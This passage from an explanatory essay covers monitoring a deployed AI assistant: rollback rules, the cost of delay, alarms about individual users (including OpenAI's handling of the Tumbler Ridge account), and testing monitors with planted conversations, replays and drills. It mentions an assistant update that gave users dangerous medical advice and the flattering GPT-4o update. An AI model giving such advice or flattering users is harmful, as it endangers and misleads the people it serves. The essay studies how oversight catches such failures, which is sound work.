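The last task is to tell the people affected. If the faulty version ran for 6.4 days, there were 7,680 harmful conversations, of which 5,120 would have occurred without the update. Nobody can tell which ones the update caused, and all those users got dangerous advice, so the company should contact all of them. The classifier described earlier would flag about 6,900 of these conversations, along with about 6,400 harmless ones. Reading them all would take more than 660 hours. Writing to everyone flagged would be quicker, and a message advising them to talk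 to a pharmacist before stopping a medicine does little harm if it reaches the wrong person.

### Options and authority

The company can choose from several responses, which differ in how much they disrupt the service. This table gives invented rules for the assistant.

| Response | When to use it | Who can order it | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a fresh sample | After every alarm | Person on duty | 50 hours of reading |
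| Pause the release | After every alarm, if some users still have the old version | Person on duty | The update arrives late |
| Restrict one topic | When the cases are severe or the fresh sample will take more than a day | Person on duty | Some harmless questions go unanswered |
| Return to the previous version | When the sample confirms the rise, or earlier for the most severe cases | Head of safety, or a deputy on call | Users lose the update's improvements |
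| Withdraw the assistant | When no available version is acceptably safe | Chief executive, after consulting the panel | Everyone loses the service |

A company can also pause work on its next system. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was halting development of its most powerful unreleased models for a little over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse*.

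The head of safety should be able to order a rollback at any time without the product team's consent. One person could then disrupt a service with a million conversations a day for no good reason. A review the next morning would limit that risk, but managers shouldn't punish someone for an unnecessary rollback that followed the rules. If they do, the next person on call will wait longer before ordering one. The panel's outside members should see every alarm and the decision that followed, so that managers can't quietly ignore an alarm.

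Several things have to be ready before the release: the limits that trigger each response, a working copy of the previous version, a rota of deputies, draft messages to users, and a rule for when the update may be released again. Negotiating these during an incident will delay the response.

### The cost of delay

The update adds 400 harmful conversations a day. If the company takes 3.4 days to detect the change (the chart's approximate average), 2 to decide and 1 to roll back, it allows

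400 × (3.4 + 2 + 1) = 2,560

extra harmful conversations. The table compares ways of reducing that number, each on its own.

| Change to the arrangement | Extra harmful conversations |
|---|---|
| None | 2,560 |
| Roll back in 6 hours instead of a day | 2,260 |
| Decide in 1 day instead of 2 | 2,160 |
| On the day of the alarm, apply a temporary fix that halves the extra harm | 1,960 |
| Release the update to a tenth of users first | 256 |

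Releasing to a tenth of users first helps most, and it doesn't have to slow detection. That tenth has 100,000 conversations a day, and reviewers can draw their usual sample of 20,000 entirely from them, so the chart works as before. But the company has to wait long enough before releasing to more users, because detection will often take longer than the average of 3.4 days. It also has to watch the right indicator. OpenAI tried its update on a small group first, but its measures showed mainly whether people liked it.

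### When a rollback does harm

Returning to an earlier version also removes whatever the update improved. Suppose the update prevents 150 equally serious harmful conversations a day about another subject, such as debt. If the chance that the alarm is real is p, a rollback prevents an average of 400p harmful conversations a day and brings back 150. It is worthwhile if

400p > 150

or p is above 37.5%. If the company has two harmful updates a year and one false alarm, two alarms in three are real, so it should roll back first and investigate afterwards. If the fresh sample then contains fewer than 100 harmful conversations, the chance that the alarm was real falls to about 4%, and the company should restore the update.

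The calculation leaves out people who have come to depend on the version being withdrawn. ChatGPT users had had the faulty April 2025 update for only a few days when OpenAI withdrew it. But many had been using GPT-4o for over a year when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 that August, and many of the Reddit complaints described earlier were about emotional attachment or support. Someone who talks to the invented assistant every evening may feel a sudden change in its manner as a loss. There may also be users who rely on it for reminders to take their tablets, and they would be in danger if the whole service disappeared overnight.

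Detecting a harm early means that withdrawing a version disrupts fewer people, because fewer have had time to adapt to it. When the harm is confined to one topic, the company can restrict that topic and leave the rest of the service intact. If it has to withdraw a version that people have used for months, it can warn them, explain why, let them export their records and offer a way to reach a human. Withdrawing the version slowly is easier on people who depend on it but prolongs the harm to others, so the severity of the harm should determine how much notice people get.

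### Alarms about one person

The alarms discussed so far concern a rate, and the company can respond to them by changing its own product. A monitor may also flag one user who seems likely to hurt someone. The company can't confirm this kind of alarm by taking a second sample, and its response directly affects the user. A mistaken response is also harder to reverse, because the company can restore an update it withdrew but can't undo a police visit.

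OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what the company does when its automated systems flag a conversation. Trained staff read the conversation in context and can dismiss the flag, ban the account or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. Users can appeal against a ban. OpenAI tells the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. For self-harm, ChatGPT directs users to crisis services, and OpenAI may alert parents who have linked their account to a teenager's.

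Before an attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI reviewed the attacker's ChatGPT account but judged that the case fell below the threshold for calling the police. On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old killed eight people at home and at a school, and then herself. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, confirmed in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company had banned the account in June 2025. An automated system had flagged the account and staff had reviewed it, but they did not identify "credible and imminent planning" and did not tell the police. About a dozen employees had debated whether to contact them, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*.

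After the ban, the attacker used ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public. A ban can stop the product from helping someone, but it can also stop the company from seeing what that person does on it, without making anyone else safer.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* reports the province's claim that one phone call to the police could have prevented the school shooting. Victims' families are also suing. Their lawyers allege that OpenAI kept quiet because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands", according to Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police.

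It is hard to know whether a call would have changed the outcome. Police had already visited the attacker's home several times over mental-health concerns. They might have treated a report as another such concern, or they might have acted because of the messages about gun violence. Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, warns against assuming that one report would certainly have prevented the attack. He argues that reporting every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police, but also that the public can't judge a reporting threshold that a company keeps private.

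In an invented example, reviewers examine 5,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five of the owners will later attack someone. Under a strict rule, which requires a stated target and time, the reviewers refer 50 accounts to the police, including two of the five. Under a looser rule, they refer 1,000, including four of the five. With the looser rule, they find two more attackers but also report 948 more people who will never attack anyone. Whether that is acceptable depends heavily on what the police do next, because a conversation with a trained officer does far less damage than an armed raid.

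OpenAI has since loosened its referral rule. O'Leary wrote that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and that the company would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today. Global News asked when the rule had changed and got no answer. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and no breakdown by country or outcome. The number suggests a looser rule need not produce thousands of referrals a quarter, but it doesn't show how many referrals were justified or how many cases still fell just short of being referred.

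One of the cases that OpenAI cited in support of its referrals is contested. After OpenAI passed information to the FBI, Brazilian police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and says investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, they could not judge whether the system had encouraged him. British Columbia's officials say OpenAI has refused to show them the Tumbler Ridge conversations. The province's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents, and OpenAI is challenging the order in court, according to CityNews' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

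A referral should include both sides of the conversation, and the company should keep the full record. Two reviewers, one with clinical training, should judge the difficult cases separately before they confer. An independent body should then read a sample of the cases the company referred and those it didn't, which would let it check the referral rule without publishing anybody's messages.

Stronger privacy protections can make this kind of review impossible. OpenAI is testing a system for business customers in which software scans their data and sends OpenAI staff only a narrow signal about the type of suspicious activity. Staff can't read the content, so they would have trouble telling a novelist from someone planning an attack unless the customer chose to share more. The design works better for alarms about patterns of use than for alarms about a person's intentions.

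### Testing the arrangement

If a monitor has raised no alarms, the system may be safe or the monitor may be broken. Testers can find out which by adding artificial harmful conversations to the stream that classifiers and reviewers examine. If the invented assistant's monitor catches 90 out of 100, its sensitivity is probably between 83% and 94%. That estimate is precise enough to reveal a fall to 60%, but not to 85%. Reviewers shouldn't know which conversations are artificial, and analysts must remove them from the published counts. Testers should also write new ones regularly so that engineers can't tune the classifier to the old ones.

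Planting artificial cases can test the whole process, from review to the staff's decision, as well as the classifier. Adding eight a day to the reviewers' sample would raise the daily average from 16 to 24, the same increase that the harmful update causes. The chart should raise an alarm after three or four days on average, and the testers can then measure how long the staff take to decide. Someone who knows about the test must be able to stop it before anyone rolls back the real service or reports an invented user to the police.

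Replay means running the current monitor on records from a past incident, in date order, to see whether and when it would have raised an alarm. For example, OpenAI could run its present release tests on the withdrawn GPT-4o update and check whether they would block it. A replay should include periods without incidents, to count false alarms. A monitor can easily pass a replay if its designers already know the incident, so an independent team should keep some past incidents hidden from them.

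O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now refer the Tumbler Ridge account tests the new rule on a single case whose outcome is already known. Canada's AI minister asked for a much better test. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reports that he wanted the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year and consider whether to refer it to the police. That would show how many other people OpenAI would report under the new rule.

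Drills test both the staff and the technical systems. The maker of the invented assistant could announce a practice alarm on a Sunday night, see who answers, and return 1% of users to the previous version. It might discover that the deputy lacks the right password, or that the old version can't read data saved by the new one. For alarms about individuals, staff could practise with fictional cases and a police contact who has agreed to take part.

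Finally, the company should record every serious harm that someone outside it found first. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI va limita accesul adolescenților la informații despre arme pe ChatGPT*, the non-profit Common Sense Media reported in October 2026 that ChatGPT's alerts to parents often came too late or not at all when teenagers' accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI could have found the same problem by using planted conversations.

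Each entry in the record should give the date of the first internal sign, if there was one, and the date when someone acted. OpenAI's testers had noticed something odd about the GPT-4o update before its release, and its staff had read the Tumbler Ridge messages eight months before the attack. More sensitive detectors would not have helped much in either case, because the failure was in deciding how to respond. If the share of harms that outsiders find first falls, the monitor may have improved, or the company may have stopped letting outsiders look.
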